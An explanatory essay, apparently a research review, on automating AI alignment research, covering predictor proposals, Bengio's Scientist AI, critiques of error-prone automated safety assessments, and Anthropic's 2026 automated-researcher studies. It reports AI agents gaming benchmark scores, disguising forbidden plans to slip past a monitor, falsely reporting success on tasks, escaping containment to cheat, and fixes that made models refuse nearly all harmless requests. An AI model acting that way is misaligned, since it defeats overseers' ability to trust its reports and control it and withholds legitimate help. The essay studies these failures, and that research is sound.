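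They tried this on GPT-3.5. When they gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. That is a sensible prediction, since a page with that title probably wouldn't contain one. Labelling the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, changed the likely author, and the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They note that the second text only claims to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

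With a much stronger model, the query would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers describe a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and date it 2050.
2. They add evidence that the post is genuine, such as news coverage and signed endorsements from experts, so that the model doesn't predict a parody.
3. The model infers what researchers might have learned by then and writes the post.
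4. People read it, check it and decide whether to use it.

Developers might first have to train the model on documents labeled with their true dates and web addresses, because GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text dated in the future as fiction.

The model runs no experiments. If the predicted post reports experimental results, they are the model's guess, and people would have to run the experiment to check them. This is level 0, though an early version might reach level 1 by also writing code. That version would imitate one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood, and who brainstorms, designs experiments and criticises arguments. Hubinger and colleagues cite Leike's 2022 proposal for a "minimal viable product" here, so they address plans for automated alignment research directly.

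### When the likeliest author is another AI

The better the research a prompt asks for, the less likely people are to have written it. A brilliant game of chess was most likely played by a person in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a full solution to alignment appeared next year, the best explanation might be that a hostile superintelligence had written it to manipulate its readers. A model that predicts text well would then imitate that superintelligence, and even a rough imitation could be dangerous to follow.

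Some invented numbers show how quickly this takes over. Suppose the model puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists at 0.1%, and that such an AI would fake whatever the prompt describes. If *q* is the chance that people would otherwise produce the research, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the answer imitates the hostile AI = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × *q*)

| What the prompt describes | Chance that people produce it (*q*) | Chance that the answer imitates the hostile AI |
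|---|---|---|
| A useful paper on a narrow problem | 50% | 0.2% |
| A major advance | 1% | 9% |
| A breakthrough within months | 0.1% | 50% |
| A full solution next year | 0.01% | 91% |

Hubinger and colleagues advise never asking a model for more than it can deliver, because doing so adds risk and gains nothing. They also suggest describing to the model a world in which AI progress has stalled, for example after a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. People in such a world are less likely to build a hostile AI later, but the description can't rule out that one already exists.

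Another remedy is to ask many modest questions in parallel. If each question carries an independent 0.2% risk, about one answer in 500 would still come from the imitated AI. Researchers also couldn't simply paste one answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would be even harder to explain. This is a serious limitation because research builds on earlier research, and Leike's 2023 plan relied on stringing short tasks together.

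Predictions can also make themselves come true. If people trade on a model's forecast that shares will fall, the shares may fall, so a model that takes its own influence into account could give whichever forecast is easiest to fulfil. It helps to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its answer, as with a counterfactual oracle, but other AI systems in that world might still be predicting what the answer would have been. A third problem is that the model might infer that its training data comes from a simulation, which a future AI could be running to steer its predictions. No prompt can rule that out, and Hubinger and colleagues think solving it will probably require ways to look inside the model.

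Even if all this works, the method can achieve at most what some group of very capable people could achieve in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. Its proponents hope that would be enough to align the next generation of models.

Despite these failures, they still call the approach the safest known way to get such abilities out of AI, up to that human limit. Their main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is very complicated to specify, which makes training more likely to produce a model that behaves well but has some simpler goal. They also think a predictor's failures are easier to reason about than an agent's.

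The argument covers only models that really are predictors. Reinforcement learning may turn a model into something else, and Hubinger and colleagues say none of their safeguards would then apply. Companies were relying heavily on reinforcement learning by 2025, so the proposal probably suits the models of 2023 better than current ones.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is designed not to imitate people because people have goals and sometimes lie. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. When the data contains a claim, the system treats the fact that someone wrote it as the observation and the truth of the claim as one possible cause.

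The system weighs theories by how short they are and how well they fit:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that needs ten extra bits starts with 1/1,024 as much weight. The system then averages over all the plausible theories instead of choosing one. If one theory implies that an action is certainly harmful and an equally good theory implies that it is harmless, the system reports a 50% chance of harm.

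Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and uses training meant to leave it with no preference about what happens in the world. The system keeps no memory between questions. The design also penalizes longer theories, which they expect to work against theories with a hidden agenda, since describing the agenda takes extra bits.

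The system reaches the one correct probability only if training fully succeeds, which may take enormous computing power, and any real version would be an approximation. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. Bengio and colleagues propose the same kind of hypothetical question as Hubinger's group to limit how much the answers influence the people who read them.

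### Who runs the experiments

People do. Scientist AI would suggest experiments, people would perform or simulate them, and the results would go back into the data. The system would favour experiments with a high expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the theories now − average uncertainty after seeing the result

In the sycophancy project, a trained copy of a model stopped giving in to mistaken users. Suppose two explanations are equally likely: the copy learned to check facts, or it learned to contradict everyone. Repeating the test with mistaken users wouldn't help distinguish them, because the copy would stand firm under either explanation. It would be much better to test the copy with users who are right. If it has a 90% chance of agreeing with them under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, this test cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to about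 0.47 bits on average.

The AI therefore does much of the work of choosing experiments, but no experiment runs until a person acts, so the design stays at level 0.

For safety research, Bengio and colleagues want to ask an AI that only answers questions whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. They would not use an agent they didn't trust for this, because it might trick people into building something that served its own goals, for instance by proposing code with an undetectable backdoor. This worry has become less hypothetical. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes real incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat at tasks and tried to avoid detection.

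This is a direct argument against using untrusted agents as alignment researchers, although it doesn't single out any company's plan. It is weaker against Clymer's proposal, which would hand over the work only after people had good evidence that the AI was trustworthy. The disagreement is then about whether people could ever get such evidence for an agent, and whether it would be easier to get for Scientist AI.

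### What LawZero has reported since

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero later described the system as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. Training includes no feedback on the results of the system's answers, so it has no chance to learn which answers lead to which outcomes.

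The design now also allows for action. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a predictor that takes no action itself but is connected to outside software that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes steps such as installing a software patch. Another layer compares the predicted consequences with safety limits before allowing a step. The system as a whole can therefore act, and its permission level would depend on which steps the limits allow. The 2025 paper had warned that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent in much this way, though it also suggested that such an agent, with guardrails, might be a good starting point for a safer agent.

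LawZero's main near-term use for the system is to check other AI. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has published a formal safety case for a system that would watch, judge and block other models. In a separate study, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models at a chosen sentence. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers use one kind during training and sometimes the other afterwards, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained.

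People did that research themselves. LawZero's list of papers includes no test of Scientist AI as a safety researcher. LawZero (2026) said in July that computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA would help train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components.

### The argument that AI should act

The hope that an answer-only system could solve AI safety is older than either proposal. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool", which works out the best action and displays it, from an agent, which takes that action. He thought an advanced tool could help enough with the theory of safe AI to make work done before the tool existed unnecessary.

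Gwern quotes this view and disputes it, arguing that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, and better wherever acting helps. This is a fair point about performance, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry that an agent may use its abilities against the people it works for.

Gwern's case is stronger for experiments. A trial that responds to results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample, and a design that concentrates on the hardest measurements can gain 50% or more over one that treats all measurements equally. But Scientist AI would also use each result to choose the next experiment, although it couldn't start the experiment itself. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as choosing which parts of an input to focus on or how long to compute, happen inside the system or its training,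 so a system that only answers could make those choices too.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor has to manage its own computation. They are more concerned about step-by-step reasoning, because a model that imitates people may divide a problem into steps that suit people rather than itself.

Answers can also lead to action. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when people ask an AI for the best plan using their available resources, those resources include the AI itself. A team that asked how to speed up its research might well be told to let the AI run the experiments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. Both answer-only proposals try to avoid this by changing what the training rewards, which is easier to propose than to carry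 out in a company whose customers want agents.

### Whether a slower system would be enough

Gwern expects customers to choose agents over AIs that only give advice. But as Leike said in 2023, an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to win customers. A slower system that people can trust might therefore be good enough for alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that even a long run of one person's best research days could be incredibly helpful.

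The slowdown would depend on how long each experiment runs compared with how long a person takes to read the result and start the next. If an experiment takes two days and the person needs half a day, the research takes 25% longer than with an agent that never waits. If an experiment takes ten minutes and the person needs an hour, the research takes seven times as long. Running experiments in batches would help, but less when each depends on the last. The restriction would therefore add proportionally less time to large training runs, where a mistake could matter most, than to the small, quick experiments that agents could most easily take over.

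Whether the delay is safe depends on what other developers do. Hubinger and colleagues use "timeout risk" for the danger that a careful developer does too little and a careless one causes a catastrophe first. They also warn that recklessly asking a model for too much costs far less than training one, so even a developer that built a good predictor would have to stop its own staff, and anyone else with a similar model, from doing so.

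## The argument that automated alignment research will contain undetected errors

Bengio's main objection to using agents for safety research is that they might trick the people they work for. Agents with no hidden aims could also mislead people, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper assumes that the research agents aren't scheming, and concludes that a company could still end up with a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system.

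### The plan they examine

The plan draws on the proposals of Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer. A company starts with an agent that can do experimental alignment work, and confirms that it isn't scheming. People and many copies of this agent then research how to align the next, slightly more capable agent. This research produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which joins the research on its successor. Agents do more of the work in each round, and the company gives them primary responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task.

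The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a company gave each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be a schemer.

In the early stage, agents try to improve alignment scores, build test environments and monitor other models. People set the targets and broad directions, so this is roughly level 4. People also put together the safety assessment, judging whether results would hold outside the experiment, whether an agent has raised a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, and whether there is enough evidence overall. Bowkis and colleagues count a survey of research staff as one possible form of assessment, and cite one that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6.

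In the later stage, agents invent new lines of research and new ways to measure success. They also write more of the safety assessments, which may come to rely on concepts that people don't know. People evaluate the results, set the overall direction and divide resources, much as a funding body does. This stage is between levels 4 and 5, and the final handover is level 5.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a company that fails to align its next system but believes it has succeeded. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming agent sabotages the plan or that nobody finds a way to align the next system. In the second case, the company knows it has failed and can hold the system back.

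### Judgements that people make badly

Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call "hard to supervise". Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is also a fuzzy task, because it is hard to write down an exact rule, but people nearly always get it right.

A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. One is deciding what a test result means. In the sycophancy example, someone has to judge whether the trained copy's improvement reveals anything about a far more capable system, and repeating the test would not settle that. The other is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. Steering a whole body of research is a third such task, because it requires deciding which directions deserve resources before anyone knows where they lead.

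Scientists have often misjudged how strong their evidence is. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Later work exposed the mistake because ideas in physics are easy to test. Psychologists, whose ideas are harder to test, have corrected their mistakes less reliably. In alignment, the decisive evidence of a mistake might come from a deployed system causing a catastrophe.

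### Why AI would make the errors harder to find

Human alignment research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find.

The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. At the same rates, reviewers now catch about 9 and miss about 17. The research has improved by much less than it seems to the reviewers, because the number of errors they catch has fallen by almost 90% while the number they miss has fallen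 by only about a third.

AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, and a reviewer wouldn't know where to look for such a leak.

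The third reason, which a reader of Leike's 2026 post raised, is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Fourth, agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections between results. Finally, a solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Optimisation pressure and shared errors apply to systems that companies could build now, while the fifth reason concerns much more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues have some evidence that current agents produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. They also say people can catch many of these errors fairly easily. They give good reasons to expect reviewers to miss different numbers of errors in human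 and AI alignment research, but they report no experiment comparing the two, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Five tests that share a flaw

Even if every result is correct, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team runs five tests for scheming and that each test misses a scheming system 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵).

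Now suppose that all five tests assume a scheming model would reveal its plans in its written reasoning. In 5% of cases the assumption is false and every test fails together. Each test still misses 20% of schemers overall, so examining the tests one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. In the other 95% of cases, each test has to miss about 15.8% of the time to keep its overall rate at 20%. The chance that all five miss is then:

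0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁵ ≈ 5%

This is about 150 times the figure for independent tests.

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Running ten tests instead of five greatly increases the team's confidence but barely improves safety. If the team initially gives the system a 10% chance of scheming, and harmless systems always pass, five clean results would lower its estimate to about 1 in 28,000, when the correct figure is about 1 in 180.

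Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all find that the next agent isn't scheming but depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. They add that such connections can appear suddenly. If a new agent is the first that can manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. A team could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the team would then be relying on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, which should help with the assumptions people know they are making.

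One reader of the paper expects people to be more skeptical. They would know that some AI research was bad but not which, so they would discount all of it. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

That is plausible, but to avoid false confidence, the team in the example would have to doubt that the tests are independent as well as doubting each test. If it only doubled its estimate of each test's miss rate, to 40%, it would put the chance that all five tests miss an error at 0.4⁵, or 1%, which is still a fifth of the true figure. With ten tests, its estimate would be 0.01%.

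### Which permissions the argument affects

The argument is much more relevant to some permissions than others.

| Level | What the AI does | How strongly the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers questions | Weakly if people can check the answer, strongly if they ask whether a system is safe |
| 1–2 | Writes code, then also runs it | Weakly for crisp tasks, since faulty code often crashes or fails a test |
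| 3 | Starts training runs | Weakly, if people chose the run and the measure of success |
| 4 | Chooses its own experiments | Moderately, since it selects much of the evidence that people see |
| 5 | Judges results and directs research | Strongly |

Tasks at the lower levels still require some judgement, since even an agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the transcript.

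Restricting an AI to answering questions gives limited protection against undetected errors. A team that asks such an AI whether its next model is safe, and believes the answer, makes the same mistake as a team that lets an agent write the safety assessment. The argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of judging safety more than it supports stopping AI from acting. Keeping people in charge isn't enough either, because they also judge safety badly.

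### Training agents to judge better

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably on the first attempt. Rewarding agents for human approval won't teach them this, because people sometimes approve wrong answers.

One alternative is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, to get an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, people could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the agent's work on the harder task, and the difficulty of judging that work was the original problem.

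The other alternative is scalable oversight, which often means splitting a hard question into easier ones. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new agent, but splitting helps as long as each question is easier to judge than the original. The answers then have to be combined. In a debate between two AIs, a claim becomes a chain of deductions, and one wrong deduction is enough to refute it. A safety assessment involves probabilities that depend on one another, as with the five tests, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

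Researchers could start measuring the problem now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results, then scoring those results by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

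### Is checking still easier than doing?

Leike has long replied to worries about oversight that people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, who set nine copies of Claude to work in April 2026, report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. However, none of the researchers had predicted how the agents would game the score, and they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward only outcomes.

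Checking research can be easier than doing it and still be unreliable. How reliable it is depends on the kind of claim, and a safety assessment contains a lot of the conceptual work that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate. The assessment also has to show that something is absent. A hacker can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but to show that it has none, somebody has to rule out every possible attack. Showing that a system is not scheming is similar, so checking that work may be not much easier than doing it.

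Leike's reply is therefore more convincing for individual experiments than for the overall estimate, which a company uses to decide whether to deploy the next system.

### Can benchmarks replace human judgement?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They had agents work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. They argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, puts it more strongly: "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

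This is a good reply for problems that have a benchmark. Nobody has to judge each of the agents' ideas, which removes the step where a persuasive write-up could win over a reviewer. But "objective" is a little too strong, since some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. People also chose the benchmarks. They picked tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following to check whether a fix had damaged the model's other abilities, but the agents could have damaged an ability that these tests don't cover.

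Chen and colleagues accept most of this. They say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmark scores are only a proxy for how a model behaves once people are using it. Agents have nothing to work towards if a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some faults may also appear only when an agent works for days, which would make every test slow and expensive. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, so that new faults are found sooner. This model could learn from real outcomes, but only for failures that somebody had noticed.

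The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Bowkis and colleagues already include agents that improve alignment scores in their early stage, with people judging what the scores mean. Benchmarks make that stage safer, but they can't show whether a system with ten good scores is trustworthy. If agents later design the benchmarks, a flaw in one benchmark would affect all the research that relied on it.

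### Claims that are unsafe to check

For some alignment claims, the most informative test is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, describes this problem in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for the institute's alignment team. Researchers often have to trade direct feedback against safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

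People who want to make AI more capable can find tests that are fairly direct and fairly safe. Griffin imagines training an AI to make money, first with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and finally by raising the value of a company through any legal means. The financial and legal risks grow at each step, but even in the last case an irresponsible company could probably learn something and try again. Griffin claims only that the feedback needn't be catastrophic, not that such an AI would be safe.

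Alignment may have nothing similar. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. The safe substitutes are suspect, especially if they reward research for looking good to people. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can ultimately measure capability through revenue, or later through chip and electricity production. The reader concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

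If that is right, automation could make the overall situation worse even while it speeds up alignment research, because it would speed up capabilities research more. Much depends on how smoothly AI improves and how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones. Leike's plan relies on small gains in ability from one generation of models to the next, so that a company can learn from mistakes while they are still survivable. The plan works less well if a small gain lets a model do serious harm for the first time, or if the model behaves differently once it has the chance to do such harm.

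Limiting an AI to answering questions doesn't avoid the problem. If Scientist AI proposed a design for a safe superintelligent agent, people could study its reasoning and test parts of the design on weaker systems, but they could check the answer directly only by building the agent.

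## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which agents did alignment research at level 4, choosing and running their own experiments. These reports are far more specific than the plans about what the agents could access and who checked them, because running an experiment requires setting actual permissions.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

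In the April study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The teacher labels examples, some incorrectly, and the student trains on those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the student perform much better than its teacher.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take under two hours. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's best possible accuracy that the student closes. If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

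Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human and agent efforts differed in both time and task. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the authors' code for the old ones.

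### What the nine agents could do

Each agent could run a small test of a hypothesis, analyse data or train a model at any point. Wen and colleagues kept the shared forum and code storage outside the agents' sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. People could watch the agents through a dashboard. The report does not mention an approval step before training runs, a limit on computing power, or web access.

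People gave each agent a vague starting direction. For example, one agent was to try tools for looking inside the model, and another to change how much weight the training gave to different examples. Nine agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much slower progress, though they still nearly tripled the authors' score.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another, which reached 0.78, prompted the student to judge each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It used these judgments to estimate how often the teacher was wrong on examples of that kind, and corrected the labels before training. Many of the successful methods came from directions the authors had expected to fail.

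### How well the methods travelled

The 0.97 figure is probably inflated, because the agents could practise on the test by submitting as many sets of answers as they liked to a server that returned their PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 at judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

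The researchers also tested one method at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies this as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, and describes no production trial of the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless calls the method it tested the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed.

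The label-correcting method depends on the student model having clear preferences of its own. On the production data, Sonnet's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple approach. A single failed trial is weak evidence about automated research in general, but it leaves the April study without an example of a method that helped a production model.

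### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to the research problem. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained the same method many times and kept the copy that happened to score best, or used the server's replies to work out a few of the correct labels.

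None of the researchers had predicted any of this behaviour. When they closed a loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions stopped the behaviour only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they rationed their submissions and kept using shortcuts. Harder test questions from a similar source did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

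A person running each experiment by hand would probably have noticed a method that never used the teacher, but a lucky training run would have been harder to spot.

### Ten faults, with more checks

Chen and colleagues kept roughly the same freedoms in August but put many more checks around them. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Besides deception and sycophancy, the faults included giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. A separate team of agents worked on each fault, as follows:

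1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and chooses a method.
3. The agent writes a short paper explaining the method before it has any results. The system then locks the text, so the agent cannot change its reasoning afterwards to fit the outcome.
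4. A Claude monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or that get training examples from the research agent or a larger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and returns the results, which go on a leaderboard and a forum that all five agents can read.

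The agents repeat steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

This design blocks some of the April exploits. An agent submits a trained model instead of a list of answers, and it never sees the test questions, so it can't work out the labels one at a time. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden, storing its data under a separate user account that the research agents couldn't read.

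### A score that punishes narrow fixes

Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed on the *n* benchmarks and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, while one that closes 100%, 50% and 0% scores zero. The ordinary average is 50% in both cases. An agent therefore can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another.

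In a side experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of three teams only one benchmark to improve. All three teams raised their own score, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks they had not seen. Some rejected methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

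### How much the fixes helped

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, according to Chen and colleagues.

They then used Petri, an automated auditing tool that scores bad behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

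The audits also show how far a benchmark score can drift from what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the faults:

| Method | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

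Methods at the top of the leaderboard did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle, and the worst method for reducing deception left the model less honest than it was without training. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault, so they leave open whether audit results really level off. The top-ranked method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the model it produced still scored 5.7 out of 10 for dishonesty when an auditor could invent the situation.

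The fixes had side effects too. Fixing any of the ten faults reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as a failure. The original abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues later changed this to "largely preserving", and replaced the title's claim that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate" alignment failures with a narrower one about well-characterized failures.

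### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then implemented and scored the ideas. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers never saw a result, while the agents typically saw about 150. This was a severe handicap because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails to improve one benchmark gets zero, and the researchers had no chance to repair such ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents.

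Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, averaged over their best methods from several runs, while the researchers closed 20%, averaged over all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Testing more methods tends to raise the best score by chance alone. If every method were equally good and random variation moved each score by about two points (one standard deviation), the best of 150 methods would score about five points above average, and the best of five about two points above. Some of the real differences are much larger than that. Chen and colleagues show that on jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

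Repeated trial and error clearly beat a single attempt, but it is less clear that the agents had better ideas than the humans. On deception, the best human idea and the winning agent's method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. Both also tried to keep the model from disputing users who were right, as the trained copy had started to do in the sycophancy example. The agent did this with pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, which the model had to accept, and the other a false one, which it had to correct.

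### Cheating in the August study

Another monitor reviewed the full record of the agents' work on all 1,601 methods, including their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of these records (2.4%) and excluded them. Some involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

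The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, which covers only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that this may not be true of later models. Opus 4.8 also did the research, approved the code and made the final decision on suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Cheating is not unique to Claude. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.1 repeatedly gamed one benchmark, although all the agents tested showed they knew the rules.

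### Larger models and a Claude successor

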